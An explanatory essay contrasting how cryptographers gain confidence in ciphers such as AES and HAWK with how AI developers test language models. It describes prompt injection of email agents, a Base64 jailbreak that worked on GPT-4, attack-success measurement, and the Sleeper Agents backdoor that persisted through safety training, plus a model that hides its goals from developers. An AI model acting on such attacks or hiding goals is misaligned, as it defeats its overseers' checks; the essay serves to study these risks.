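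This certainty would be a weakness if the cipher stopped there. Two random 16-byte blocks match in at least one position about 6% of the time, so an attacker who submitted a hundred pairs of messages and never saw a match could be almost sure that the box did not contain a random function. Later rounds have to hide this pattern, and nobody has proved that they hide every pattern an attacker might use.

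### A trillion weights

In October 2026 the French company Mistral unveiled Mistral Large 4, which has one trillion parameters, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026). Nearly all of these are weights, and a person reading one weight per second would need about 32,000 years to read them all. Many leading developers do not publish parameter counts for their models, but Mistral lists this one as open-weight, which means that outsiders can obtain the weights.

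The program that runs a language model is fairly small. It mostly multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed pattern, and a good programmer can rewrite it from a description. Given the same weights and prompt, the rewritten program calculates the same probabilities for the next word fragment, apart from tiny rounding differences. An open-weight model is therefore as exactly defined as AES, in the sense that anyone can know every number in it.

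People can know every number in a system without understanding what the numbers do. DES, the cipher that AES replaced, contained eight tables that its designers published in the 1970s without fully explaining them. Anyone could implement DES exactly, but some outsiders suspected that the tables hid a back door. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed that they had chosen the tables to resist an attack method that was not yet publicly known. The AES table, by contrast, comes from a published formula. The formula can also help attackers, and a 2026 attack on a shortened version of AES depends on it, as the blog post *An improved attack on 7-round AES* explains. Nobody can give a comparable design reason or formula for a model's weights, because training produced them. Tools for reading a model's internals have so far recovered only part of what the weights do.

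A specification lets people check a system without understanding how it works. A programmer can check a program against the AES standard without understanding why the cipher is secure. Similarly, a model trained only to multiply whole numbers would have a perfect specification even if nobody understood its weights, because anyone could check its answers with a calculator. A general-purpose assistant has no such specification. Developers publish guidelines for how their assistants should behave, but these are written in ordinary language and do not determine what any weight should be. Checking a copy of the weights against the original verifies only that they were copied correctly.

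The assistant's answer also depends on chance and on everything in its context, including earlier messages and any documents it has read. The model calculates probabilities for the next fragment, and the program usually picks one at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers can make the answers more repeatable by having the program always choose the most likely fragment, but a slight rewording of the question may still change the answer.

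### The trusted computing base

Engineers who secure whole computers use the term trusted computing base, or TCB, for the parts of a system that must work for it to be secure. "Trusted" means only that everyone depends on them. If the part of an operating system that separates users' files fails, no application can protect its files. A game on the same computer can be full of bugs without endangering those files, as long as the operating system confines it. Engineers therefore try to keep the TCB small enough to check and out of an attacker's reach. Christodorescu and colleagues go further and define the TCB as a component or assumption that the attacker cannot influence.

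An agent that handles email fails on both counts if its model alone decides what to do. The TCB then includes all the model's weights, and any stranger who emails the user can influence the model. Christodorescu and colleagues call such a TCB "probabilistic and opaque". They point out that engineers can formally verify some properties of a traditional system but cannot prove that a language model will always enforce a policy.

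Opacity is a more serious problem than randomness. Cryptographers also accept some risk from chance, but they can calculate the probability that an attacker guesses the key. An AI agent that failed on only one input in 2¹²⁸, whatever an attacker did, would be safe enough for practical use, but developers can't calculate such a figure for a model because its workings are opaque.

### Bugs in deployed cryptography

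Most people use AES through a software library, which may also handle dozens of other ciphers, file formats and network messages. Such a library can have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and AES's small size does not protect users from bugs in the rest of that code.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in the world's most popular cryptography libraries, in their code for the TLS and SSH protocols and for AES-GCM, an authenticated encryption mode. Some would have let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt private communications. Anthropic mentioned three important examples but withheld details because two of them had no fix yet, so outsiders could not immediately judge how serious they were. It attributed all the weaknesses to mistakes in the implementations rather than in the algorithms.

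Anthropic also describes logic bugs, which it defines as gaps between what code does and what its specification or security model requires. These are hard to find automatically because the program never does anything obviously forbidden, such as reading memory it shouldn't. But once somebody suspects such a bug, they can check the code against the written requirements. When a chatbot gives bad advice, its developer may agree that the answer was bad but can't point to a faulty line of code.

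Some cryptographers remove implementation bugs by writing a mathematical specification of an algorithm and a fast program, then proving that the two agree on every input. A computer checks each step of the proof, and another tool translates the program into a common language such as C. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes HACL*, a library built this way. It has about 245,000 lines of F*, a language for programs and proofs, from which the tools generate about 135,000 lines of ordinary code. The proofs show that the code computes the right function and never uses memory incorrectly, but not that the algorithms themselves are secure.

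Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptography, acknowledges that HACL* has had several bugs in nine years of use. Critics have also found bugs in libcrux, another of its libraries. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy in a public dispute with Cryspen, reported two mistakes in libcrux's mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a new standard for agreeing on secret keys. It also reported a mistake in a proof that the documentation described as complete. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen had responded to earlier criticism by saying that one bug was in fallback code for a particular type of machine and another was in an unverified wrapper around HACL*.

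A later post by Symbolic Software criticised the tool that translates Rust programs into F* for verification. If the translation changes a program's meaning, the proof applies to a slightly different program from the one people run. The post described three kinds of mismatch.

Even if all these criticisms are correct, verification greatly reduces the amount of code people must trust. A reviewer still has to check the specification, the tools and the unverified wrappers, but not every line of the fast program. An AI developer has no specification of a good answer to verify a model against, and even with one, proving things about a trillion weights would take a great deal of work.

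### Small parts around a large model

Developers can still put small, checkable programs around the model. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. The agent only needs permission to open that issue and write in its comment box. If ordinary software enforces these limits, developers can say, without understanding the model's weights, that an attacker who takes complete control of the model can at worst post a bad comment on issue 745.

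Such limits only work if the software can tell what the agent is doing. A browser agent controls a website through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicking in a certain part of the screen would break when the page changed. ceLLMate, a system that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, instead checks the messages that the browser sends to the website, where posting a comment looks different from deleting a project. Two other systems, CaMeL and FIDES, have the agent write a short program for the whole task before it acts. Other software can then analyse that program like any other code. This works if the agent has tools with clear meanings, such as one that sends a given text to a given address.

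Somebody also has to set the limits for each task. If the user next asks the agent to summarise issue 745, the agent no longer needs permission to write. But it may already have read comments from strangers, and an attacker could use those to influence any new policy the model proposes. The developer could safely start again by erasing everything the agent has read, but the agent would lose information it may need. If the developer instead lets the model set the policy after reading the comments, the model is back in the TCB. Christodorescu and colleagues list predicting policies securely as an open problem.

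Like the information-flow rules in FIDES, these limits do not restrict what the model writes, so it could still claim that the work is finished when it isn't. A chatbot only produces text, so its developer has almost nothing else to restrict. Small components therefore give developers much of the cryptographer's advantage for an agent whose harmful actions are easy to list, but little of it for a chatbot.

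### Shortened ciphers and small models

Cryptographers also study weakened versions of a cipher, such as AES with fewer rounds. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), they do this because the methods might someday extend to the full cipher and because the results help people estimate how strong it is. Mythos Preview found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, that recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer. The attack does not work on the full cipher. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent.

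There is good reason to think that adding rounds to a cipher does not weaken it. Suppose someone had a method for telling ten-round AES from a random function. Given a box containing seven-round AES, they could encrypt each output for three more rounds with their own round keys and apply the method to the results. The method would therefore work against seven rounds too, so experts' failure to break seven rounds is evidence that ten are secure. The argument is exact only if the round keys are all independent, and AES derives them from a single key, but it explains why cryptographers take results on shortened ciphers seriously.

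Scaled-down ciphers also let researchers test attacks that would take too long to run in full. The seven-round attack on AES would take too long, so researchers ran the whole attack on a toy version of AES with a 24-bit key, which has only about 17 million possible values. They also used a proof checker to confirm the central equation. According to the blog post, this does not prove that the complete attack works, but it gives other cryptographers specific parts to check.

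AI researchers likewise experiment on small models, and some of what they learn carries over well to larger ones. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) says the company accurately predicted the model's final training error from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. Some abilities were harder to predict. On one test, which asked whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

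A small model's resistance to attack can be especially misleading. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tried harmful requests written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The requests often worked on GPT-4 but largely failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 because it could not reliably decode them. A developer who had tested only GPT-3.5 would have had no reason to expect the attack to work on GPT-4.

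Adding rounds to AES repeats an operation that cryptographers have already studied, so they can argue that the extended cipher is at least as secure as the original. The same argument doesn't apply to a larger AI model, because training it produces a new set of weights, which may support abilities the smaller model never had. Its developer has to repeat the tests on the larger model and may also need new tests for any new abilities.

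## Long public attack on a fixed target

AES has no security proof, so people trust it largely because attacks on it have failed. Skilled cryptographers have tried to break it since its designers published it in 1998. They have all attacked the same design, down to the last entry in the S-box, so each failure adds to the evidence that AES is secure.

### Everything public except the key

Armies once relied heavily on hiding how their ciphers worked. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in France, published six rules for military ciphers. One was that it should cause no trouble if the enemy stole the system, so only the key has to stay secret. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) also quotes Shannon's shorter version, "The enemy knows the system being used."

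An army can replace a stolen key in minutes but may need years to replace every cipher machine. Hall and colleagues concede that secrecy helps a little, since an attacker first has to work out what the system does. They object that designers come to depend on the secrecy, and that outsiders who might have reported a flaw never see the design. For example, the maker of the Mifare Classic, a chip card used on public transport in many cities, kept its cipher secret from the 1990s on. In 2007 and 2008 researchers reconstructed the cipher, partly by photographing the chip through a microscope, and were soon recovering keys within seconds.

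Publishing a design helps only if somebody studies it, as Bruce Schneier has warned about open-source software. Cryptographers encourage this by treating a good attack as a research result in its own right. Hall and colleagues note that attack papers used to be controversial but are now common at security conferences.

### Contests

NIST has run much of this work as open contests. It accepted 15 ciphers as candidates for AES in 1998, and anyone could attack them. Several cryptographers found an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, during the conference where its designers presented it. NIST cut the field to five in 1999 and chose Rijndael in 2000.

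During the contest, NIST also recorded each finalist's security margin, meaning how many of its rounds were beyond the reach of known attacks. By 2000 there were attacks on seven of the ten rounds of Rijndael's 128-bit version, though they were far from practical. NIST rated this margin adequate and that of Serpent, a slower finalist with 32 rounds, high. Twenty-five years later, attacks on versions of Rijndael with fewer rounds still reach only seven. An attack from 2011 covers all ten, but it is only about four times faster than trying every key.

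A second contest began in 2016 because a large quantum computer could break RSA and the other public-key schemes in common use. NIST accepted 69 candidates and reduced them to 26, then to 15, before choosing four in 2022 and a fifth in 2025. Some promising candidates failed late. Rainbow was one of three signature finalists when Ward Beullens showed in early 2022 that a laptop could recover a key for Rainbow's smallest version in a weekend.

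SIKE got even further. In July 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth round of study, and a few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it. A SIKE user's secret is a path through a network of elliptic curves, and the public key includes the curve at the end of the path. In the smallest version, one of the two users takes 137 steps with about three choices at each, which gives roughly 10⁶⁵ possible paths. The public key must also include extra points so that both users can arrive at the same shared secret. Castryck and Decru realised that a theorem published by Ernst Kani in 1997 lets an attacker use these points to test whether a guess at the next step is right. The attacker can therefore find the path one step at a time instead of searching through whole paths. The attack took about an hour on an ordinary computer.

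The idea behind SIKE had been public for 11 years by then, and Kani's theorem for 25. Some cryptographers who knew about elliptic curves had worried about the extra points that SIKE publishes, but nobody had connected them with the theorem. SQIsign, a related signature scheme, does not publish such points and is still a candidate in a third NIST contest.

That contest, for additional signature schemes, had 40 candidates in July 2023, 14 in October 2024 and nine in May 2026, according to Hawk, the web page of the team behind one entry. An attack does not always eliminate a scheme. In *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, Le (February 2026) announced an attack that weakened eight of the 11 proposed versions of a candidate called SNOVA. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) still listed SNOVA, along with HAWK.

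### Sixty hours on HAWK

HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. On ordinary squared paper, for example, you can reach every crossing point by adding and subtracting the arrows (5, 3) and (3, 2), so these two arrows describe the whole grid. Suppose somebody publishes only their squared lengths, 34 and 13, and the number 5·3 + 3·2 = 21, which reflects the angle between them. An attacker wants to find the grid's axes, two perpendicular arrows of length 1. The difference between the published arrows has squared length 34 − 2·21 + 13 = 5, so it is shorter than either. Subtracting it from the second arrow gives an arrow of squared length 2, and two more subtractions give the axes.

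HAWK's public key is a table of such numbers for a grid with 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions, and the secret key lets its holder recover the axes. Nobody knows a fast way to find the axes in so many dimensions without that key. The best general method searches for short arrows within blocks of a few hundred dimensions at a time, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with block size.

The assumption that this is hard was fairly new. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) shows how HAWK's designers had to adjust the assumption as they learned more. For example, they found that anyone could compute a certain symmetry of the lattice, so they changed their security game so that an adversary no longer won by finding that symmetry. When NIST advanced HAWK in May 2026, it asked for more analysis of the assumption.

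Researchers already suspected that symmetries were the weak point. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved that anyone who found another suitable symmetry could recover the key by searching a lattice with about half as many dimensions. Their result did not yet threaten HAWK because they did not know how to find such a symmetry. Pulles (2025) titled a talk at a NIST conference *Hawk: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (an automorphism is a symmetry).

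Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found the missing symmetry. Several copies of the model worked together with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea too early, but another kept working on it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that it worked. The person overseeing them knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised on organisation, such as how to keep track of ideas. Anthropic says that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing.

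Straznickas and Weis explain the attack in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. HAWK's entries are lists of coefficients, like those of a polynomial, and the symmetry comes from reversing the sign of every second coefficient. Earlier attacks had mostly used a different operation. Anyone can use the sign reversal to compute a second, smaller lattice from the public key, and an attacker who finds a particular one of its shortest arrows can recover the secret key. The table shows how large a block or lattice the attacker has to search in the hardest step, and the estimated computation for the whole attack.

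| Version | Size of hardest search, before | After | Estimated cost, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

HAWK-256 is a weakened version of HAWK that the designers offered as a target for attacks and never proposed for real use. The attack on it now takes about 67 million times less computation than before. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's program should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. It then signs a message with the recovered key and checks the signature with HAWK's official software. Anyone with such a server can run the program and verify the result independently.

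Breaking the two larger versions of HAWK would still take far too much computation. Anthropic says the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half, which is about right for the size of the search but overstates the drop in estimated computation. For HAWK-512, the exponent of that estimate falls from 150 to 108, or by 28%. HAWK-1024 is still harder to break after the attack than HAWK-512 was supposed to be before it.

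HAWK's users could therefore have switched to the larger version, but its signatures are 1,221 bytes rather than 555. Falcon, a lattice scheme that NIST had already chosen, has signatures of about 666 bytes and isn't affected by the attack. HAWK had few advantages besides its small size and speed. On 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic's announcement, the designers withdrew it from the contest. They explained on their page that simple repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive.

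### Seven rounds of AES

On the same day, Anthropic announced an improved attack on a version of AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven. The model's first replies were that there was nothing to find in the most-studied block cipher. A researcher sent a few short messages insisting on a publishable result, and the model produced the central idea about three days later. This attack also cost roughly $100,000 in computing.

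The attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker works forward from the message and backward from the ciphertext, looking for keys for which the two calculations agree at some point in between. The attacker stores one set of results in a large table to avoid recomputing them. In the best earlier attack, one stage had to try all 256 values of an unknown byte and look up each result in the table. Mythos Preview found a way to compute a fingerprint that is the same whatever the byte is, so the attacker needs only one lookup. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found savings elsewhere. The new attack is between 200 and 800 times faster than the earlier one, depending on how one measures the running time.

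The attack is still impractical. The attacker needs the ciphertexts of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts, all encrypted under the same key. A machine that encrypted a billion billion blocks a second would need more than a million years to produce them. The attack also does not work against the full ten rounds.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thought the two results differed greatly in quality. On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, he called the AES attack a modest improvement on work from 2013. Even after obtaining all the ciphertexts, an attacker would need about 2⁸⁹ cipher operations. Nobody can run the attack in full, so he was not sure how much of the speed-up would remain if somebody worked out every detail. He thought the HAWK result was very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard. But he stressed that the model had applied well-known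 tools more thoroughly than anyone before it and had used no fundamentally new mathematics.

The difference also affected how hard the attacks were to check. Running a program that recovers keys is enough to confirm the attack on HAWK-256. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers by training, needed nearly a month to become confident in an attack on AES that the model had developed in about a week.

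### What the years of review were worth

HAWK's failure could mean that years of expert review are worth very little. Anthropic describes two rounds of review over two years, which if anything understates how long experts had to examine it, since the designers published HAWK in 2022 and entered it in the contest in June 2023.

But the number of years a scheme has been public is a poor measure of how much review it has had. Roberta Faux, head of cryptography at the security company Arqit, told Live Science (*AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption systems*) that perhaps a few dozen people in the world seriously scrutinise a candidate like HAWK. In her view, beating two years of review mostly shows how thin the review was. If 30 people each spent two weeks a year on HAWK for three years, they would do about three and a half years of work for one person. They would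 also have had other candidates to study.

Results from CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks drawn mainly from four NIST contests, support Faux's point. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), five leading models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes with known practical attacks. That could be partly memory, because the models may have read about these attacks in training. But each model also broke between six and 12 full-strength schemes with no known practical attack, and one found an error in the published security proof of the KINDI scheme. Many contest entries seem to have 
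stayed unbroken because few people had looked at them closely.

Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, has a more favourable view of the reviewers. He says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Van Gent thought that only one modest step had been missing, and Ducas argues that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction. Ducas also mentions that a person reached similar results later the same week. This is weaker evidence if that person already knew that an attack existed, because knowing that is a big hint. Still, Straznickas and Weis rely on earlier papers by Ducas and by van Gent and Pulles, so the model completed an attack that human reviewers had partly built.

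The reviewers made mistakes too. On 25 June 2026 Cong Ling and three colleagues published a different attack on HAWK, which they thought would run in polynomial time if four unproven assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days implementing much of it with the help of AI models. One step of the attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a tiny version of HAWK and in none of 51 trials on a version twice as large. He traced the problem to the fourth assumption, that the chance of success falls only slowly as the scheme gets larger. He published his analysis ten days after the paper. Ling later wrote on NIST's public forum that AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis, and that his team had been outpaced twice, once in finding an attack and once in checking one.

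The results for AES suggest that long review helps. At about the same cost, the same model reduced the work needed to attack HAWK-256 by a factor of millions, but improved the attack on seven-round AES by a factor of at most 800 and didn't reach an eighth round. AES had received far more attention, so an easy improvement was less likely to be left. But the two targets also differ in kind. Green compares designing a cipher like AES to burying a tractor in quicksand and pouring cement over it. A public-key scheme can't be such a mess, because it has to contain a hidden mathematical shortcut for the holder of the private key, and an attacker may find another route to it. He thinks too few people have ever studied these problems, even RSA, to be sure that no good attacks remain. So the comparison can't show how much of AES's resistance is due to its age.

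For someone choosing a scheme today, how long it has been public matters less than who has attacked it and with what tools. A candidate that only a few dozen people have examined now deserves less trust than it did before July 2026. But standards bodies can afford to spend $100,000 on attacking each finalist, and a scheme that survives several such attempts would deserve more trust than HAWK ever had. Saarinen points out that AI cannot find flaws that aren't there. The attacks must come before people depend on the scheme, as they did with HAWK. A similar discovery about a public-key scheme in wide use would be much more dangerous, because anyone who had recorded encrypted messages could then read them.

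### Ten years of attacks on image classifiers

In machine learning, the closest problem to such a fixed target is robustness to small changes in a picture. Researchers have worked on it since about 2013. They soon agreed on standard sets of pictures and standard limits on the changes, and many published their code. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from about 2024, Carlini estimated that they had written some 9,000 papers on the subject in ten years, with very limited progress.

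Carlini demonstrated how one defence failed. A leading security conference had accepted it earlier that year. The classifier labelled about 92% of pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack, meant to lower the classifier's accuracy, accuracy rose to 100% on the pictures he tested, so the attack was clearly not working. He changed one character in the code so that the attack moved each picture in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

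Other failures were just as basic. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, a 2019 talk, Carlini described how he and his colleagues retested nine defences published at one leading conference in 2018 and found seven broken. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) wrote about a paper that reported mathematically impossible results: more than 60% accuracy on pictures of the ten handwritten digits, even if an attacker could change every pixel by half the range from black to white. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier can be right more than 10% of the time. Carlini broke the defence by changing one line of code. Its designers repaired it twice, and each time he broke it again by changing one line.

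By then he had broken more than 30 published defences. He complained that hundreds of people could do the same but hardly anyone did, much as Faux complained about the reviewers of HAWK.

The best defences had also stopped improving much, so careless papers don't explain everything. Since 2020 researchers have compared defences using AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Progress when it came out was steady enough to predict about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack by the time of Carlini's talk, but the scores levelled off. The researchers who achieved the best result in 2024, about 74%, estimated that people would get only about 90% of the same altered pictures right. In March 2025, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues) still described the problem as largely unsolved. That assessment relied on Carlini, so it is not a separate measurement,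 and classifiers built since then may have done better.

This history makes it doubtful that AI developers could get the cryptographers' results just by copying their habits. The image researchers had a fixed problem, public code and attacks that anyone could run, and after a decade they had learned mainly that most of their defences did not work. Many recent defences for language models likewise looked strong in their designers' tests but failed when testers adapted their attacks to the particular defence. Cryptographers also discard most of their designs, but they have usually had something stronger to fall back on.

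### What counts as a break

In his 2019 talk, Carlini compared what different fields count as a break, and credited the comparison to the computer scientist David Evans. A cryptographer designs a scheme so that an attack succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and considers it broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. Computer security engineers aim for about 2⁻³² and consider a system broken at 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. In machine learning the target is 2⁻¹, and a defence counts as broken at 2⁰, meaning the attack always works.

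These round numbers are illustrative and don't all refer to the same kind of attempt, but they fit the results fairly well. The best classifier in 2024 was right 74% of the time under attack, so it failed on about a quarter of the pictures, or 2⁻².

Because cryptographers hold ciphers to such a high standard, they get early warnings. A thief cannot use the attack on seven-round AES, but cryptographers learn from it that a real attack is slightly closer, and they can plan a replacement years before anyone is in danger. Someone who defends a classifier or a chatbot gets no such warning, because attackers can already exploit the failures that tests reveal.

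A high failure rate also makes progress hard to measure. Beyer and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 harmful prompts. The measured success rate is 50%, but allowing for chance, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 42% to 58%, so a new defence that lowered it by five percentage points would be hard to distinguish from luck. Measuring the rate to within one point would take nearly 10,000 prompts, and the usual test sets have 100 to 500.

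### Why AI testing adds up to less

AES-128 has not changed since 2001, so a cryptographer who attacks it today can start from a paper published in 2013. AI models are replaced much sooner. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that attacked HAWK, in April 2026, and by the time it published the attack in July, it already had an update called Mythos 5. Someone who spends six months looking for weaknesses in a model may finish after most users have moved to its successor.

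Outsiders also can't examine many models properly. Hall and colleagues observe that AI companies have generally preferred to hide how they collect data, train their models and adjust them. A developer can add a filter or retrain a model without telling anyone, and a tester who sees an attack stop working may not know which change caused it. Researchers also face legal uncertainty because companies' policies on what testers may do differ and are sometimes unclear.

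AI companies have a better excuse for secrecy than the makers of secret ciphers had. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, all of a cipher's security is in a short key that is easy to replace, so the designer can publish everything else. A language model has no such key. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot take the copies back. Hall and colleagues want companies to decide deliberately what to disclose and to whom, rather than make everything public. A company could do this by giving selected outside testers more access than the public has.

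Even when researchers test the same model, their scores may not be comparable. Some use as few as 40 prompts from a larger set, often without explaining how they chose them. Researchers also allow the attacker different amounts of effort. One common attack runs the model about 256,000 times for each harmful request, and another asks it for at most 60 answers.

Small technical choices also affect an attack's measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one standard attack against one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, under several reasonable settings, varying details such as the hidden formatting around the user's message and the precision of the stored weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. When they also left out the developer's standing instructions to the model, it fell to 47%. If one paper reported 85% and another 71%, a reader might conclude that the second had the better defence,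 although neither had changed the model's training. Claimed attacks on a cipher don't have this problem, because the standard specifies every bit and everyone counts plaintexts and operations in much the same way.

AI researchers can reply that they accumulate a different kind of knowledge. A trick that works on one chatbot often works on others, and testers can try old tricks on every new model. Methods of testing also carry over when the model changes. Carlini learned simple warning signs from his experience with image classifiers, such as a classifier becoming more accurate under attack, and he said he could tell within two days whether any new image defence worked.

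But Carlini added in the same talk that he didn't think anyone could do this for a language model defence. Testers have learned more since then and may eventually get as good at it as he is with images, but they would still mainly be learning how to find failures. A tester who fails to break a chatbot learns something about that version but has to start again when the developer replaces it, whereas a cryptographer who fails to break AES adds a little to the case for trusting the same cipher next year.

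## White-box access and iteration

AI developers replace their models so often that outside testers keep having to start on a new one. But each replacement gives the developer a chance to fix the last model's faults, a chance cryptographers rarely get. Once companies have built a cipher into millions of devices, replacing it can take decades. Even then, the new cipher does not protect messages that an attacker recorded while the old one was in use.

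### What a developer can do

Suppose a developer finds that an assistant sometimes invents medical references. The developer can record the model's activations while it writes a false reference and compare them with those for a real one. The developer also chooses the training data, and can therefore search it for documents that may have caused the problem and add examples of an assistant admitting that it doesn't know. The developer can easily load the model from a saved state and repeat a conversation a thousand times, changing one word each time. The model remembers nothing between runs, so it can't grow tired or suspicious as a human subject might. If last month's version didn't invent references, comparing the two versions helps to find the cause. The developer can delay the release until a fix works. If users find the problem after release, the developer can replace the model on its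 own servers, and everyone gets the corrected version at once.

A cryptographer has as much access to a cipher as an AI developer has to a model, and can change any part of it before publication. But the danger comes from attackers, and the cryptographer can't examine someone who will attack the cipher in twenty years with a method nobody has thought of yet. An AI developer worried about misalignment is in a better position because the model itself might cause the harm, and it stays on the developer's computers unless the developer publishes the weights. This access helps less against jailbreaks, where the attacker is a user and the developer sees only the prompts.

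Developers rely most on the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the error would change if each weight rose slightly. For example, a tiny model might have two weights, 1 and 2, which it multiplies by two inputs, 3 and 1, and add the results to get 5. If the right answer is 4, the squared error is 1. A small increase in the first weight raises the squared error by about six times that increase, and a small increase in the second raises it by about twice that increase, so the gradient is (6, 2). The training program subtracts a hundredth of the gradient from the weights, which makes them 0.94 and 1.98. The output is now 4.8, and the squared error has fallen to 0.64. Repeating this step is called gradient descent.

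Someone who could see only a model's output would have to change each weight separately and measure the effect, which for a model with a trillion weights means a trillion runs for a single step. The backpropagation algorithm calculates the whole gradient with about as much computation as three runs. It works for any measure of error that changes smoothly with the weights. Testers can also use it to calculate the gradient with respect to the input, as they do when they attack image classifiers.

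### The argument that AI is easy to control

Nora Belrose, a researcher in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), based an argument for optimism on white-box access in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay against a moratorium on AI research. She and Quintin Pope expanded the argument later that year in *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

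Belrose and Pope compare training a model with raising a child. A parent can't see which of a child's 86 billion neurons are firing or adjust the connections between them, and can only use examples, rewards and punishments. Children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents intend, but most people still grow up reasonably considerate. A developer can adjust every connection in a model directly, and so ought to do better than a parent. Belrose adds that the brain's own reward system also adjusts connections directly, using simple rules, and reliably gives people traits such as empathy and parental feeling.

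Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI modelled on the brain might work, objected to this comparison in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He thinks people are considerate mostly because they are born with drives that make them want to fit in, so he credits evolution rather than parents. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would fill hundreds of lines of code, and says nobody knows what they are. Developers reward the answers that adults prefer, which is different from reproducing the drives that made those adults. Byrnes doesn't offer this as a reason for pessimism. He says that if ratings capture adult preferences well enough, optimists should argue that directly, without appealing to childhood.

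Belrose also argues that it would be very hard for a model to keep a harmful plan through training. Everything the model computes enters the gradient. A secret plan to kill the user does not help earn good ratings, and gradient descent tends to produce the simplest solution that works, so she expects training to make such a plan less likely.

The mathematics supports only part of this. The gradient shows how to reduce the error on the training examples. If a plan has no effect on the answers to those examples, the weights that serve only that plan have a gradient of zero, and the training step doesn't change them. The joint essay answers that training can dismantle the idle circuitry and reuse it to improve performance. That may often happen, but it doesn't always. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023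 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the habit. Because the researchers instilled this habit deliberately, the experiment can't show how often training would produce one by accident.

### Whether training thinks back

Pope had objected earlier in 2023 that developers training a model face no adversary. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But a training method that gives a model good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because the mathematics of training does not change in response.

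He also thinks that models tolerate changes far better than cryptographic systems do. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model hardly affects its performance. But a website that stores passwords safely adds a random string to each one before hashing it, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. A programmer who adds the string after hashing loses nearly all the protection.

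One critic replied that computer security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system is "thinking back". Pope answered that the laws of training do not think back, although he agreed that a misaligned model would. The critic accepted that training is neutral, but said it is still a search for whatever scores well and expected most choices of data and scoring to produce a model with the wrong goals. Developers would then have to look for flaws in those choices before training, when no opponent exists yet.

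They disagree mainly about how hard it is to hit the target with ordinary care. Pope's figure also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. If one training run in a hundred fails by producing a rude assistant, the developer will notice and run it again, but the developer may release an assistant that hides its goals. A method that works 99% of the time is therefore close to a full solution only if the developer can tell which runs failed.

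### Having the weights and understanding them

Nate Soares of MIRI replied to the joint essay in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. He agreed that having the weights is a reason for hope, but saw a huge gap between having them and understanding what goes on inside the model. He thought interpretability research was closing this gap too slowly. He also worried that researchers who study a model's internals may well learn how to make models more capable before they learn how to make them safe.

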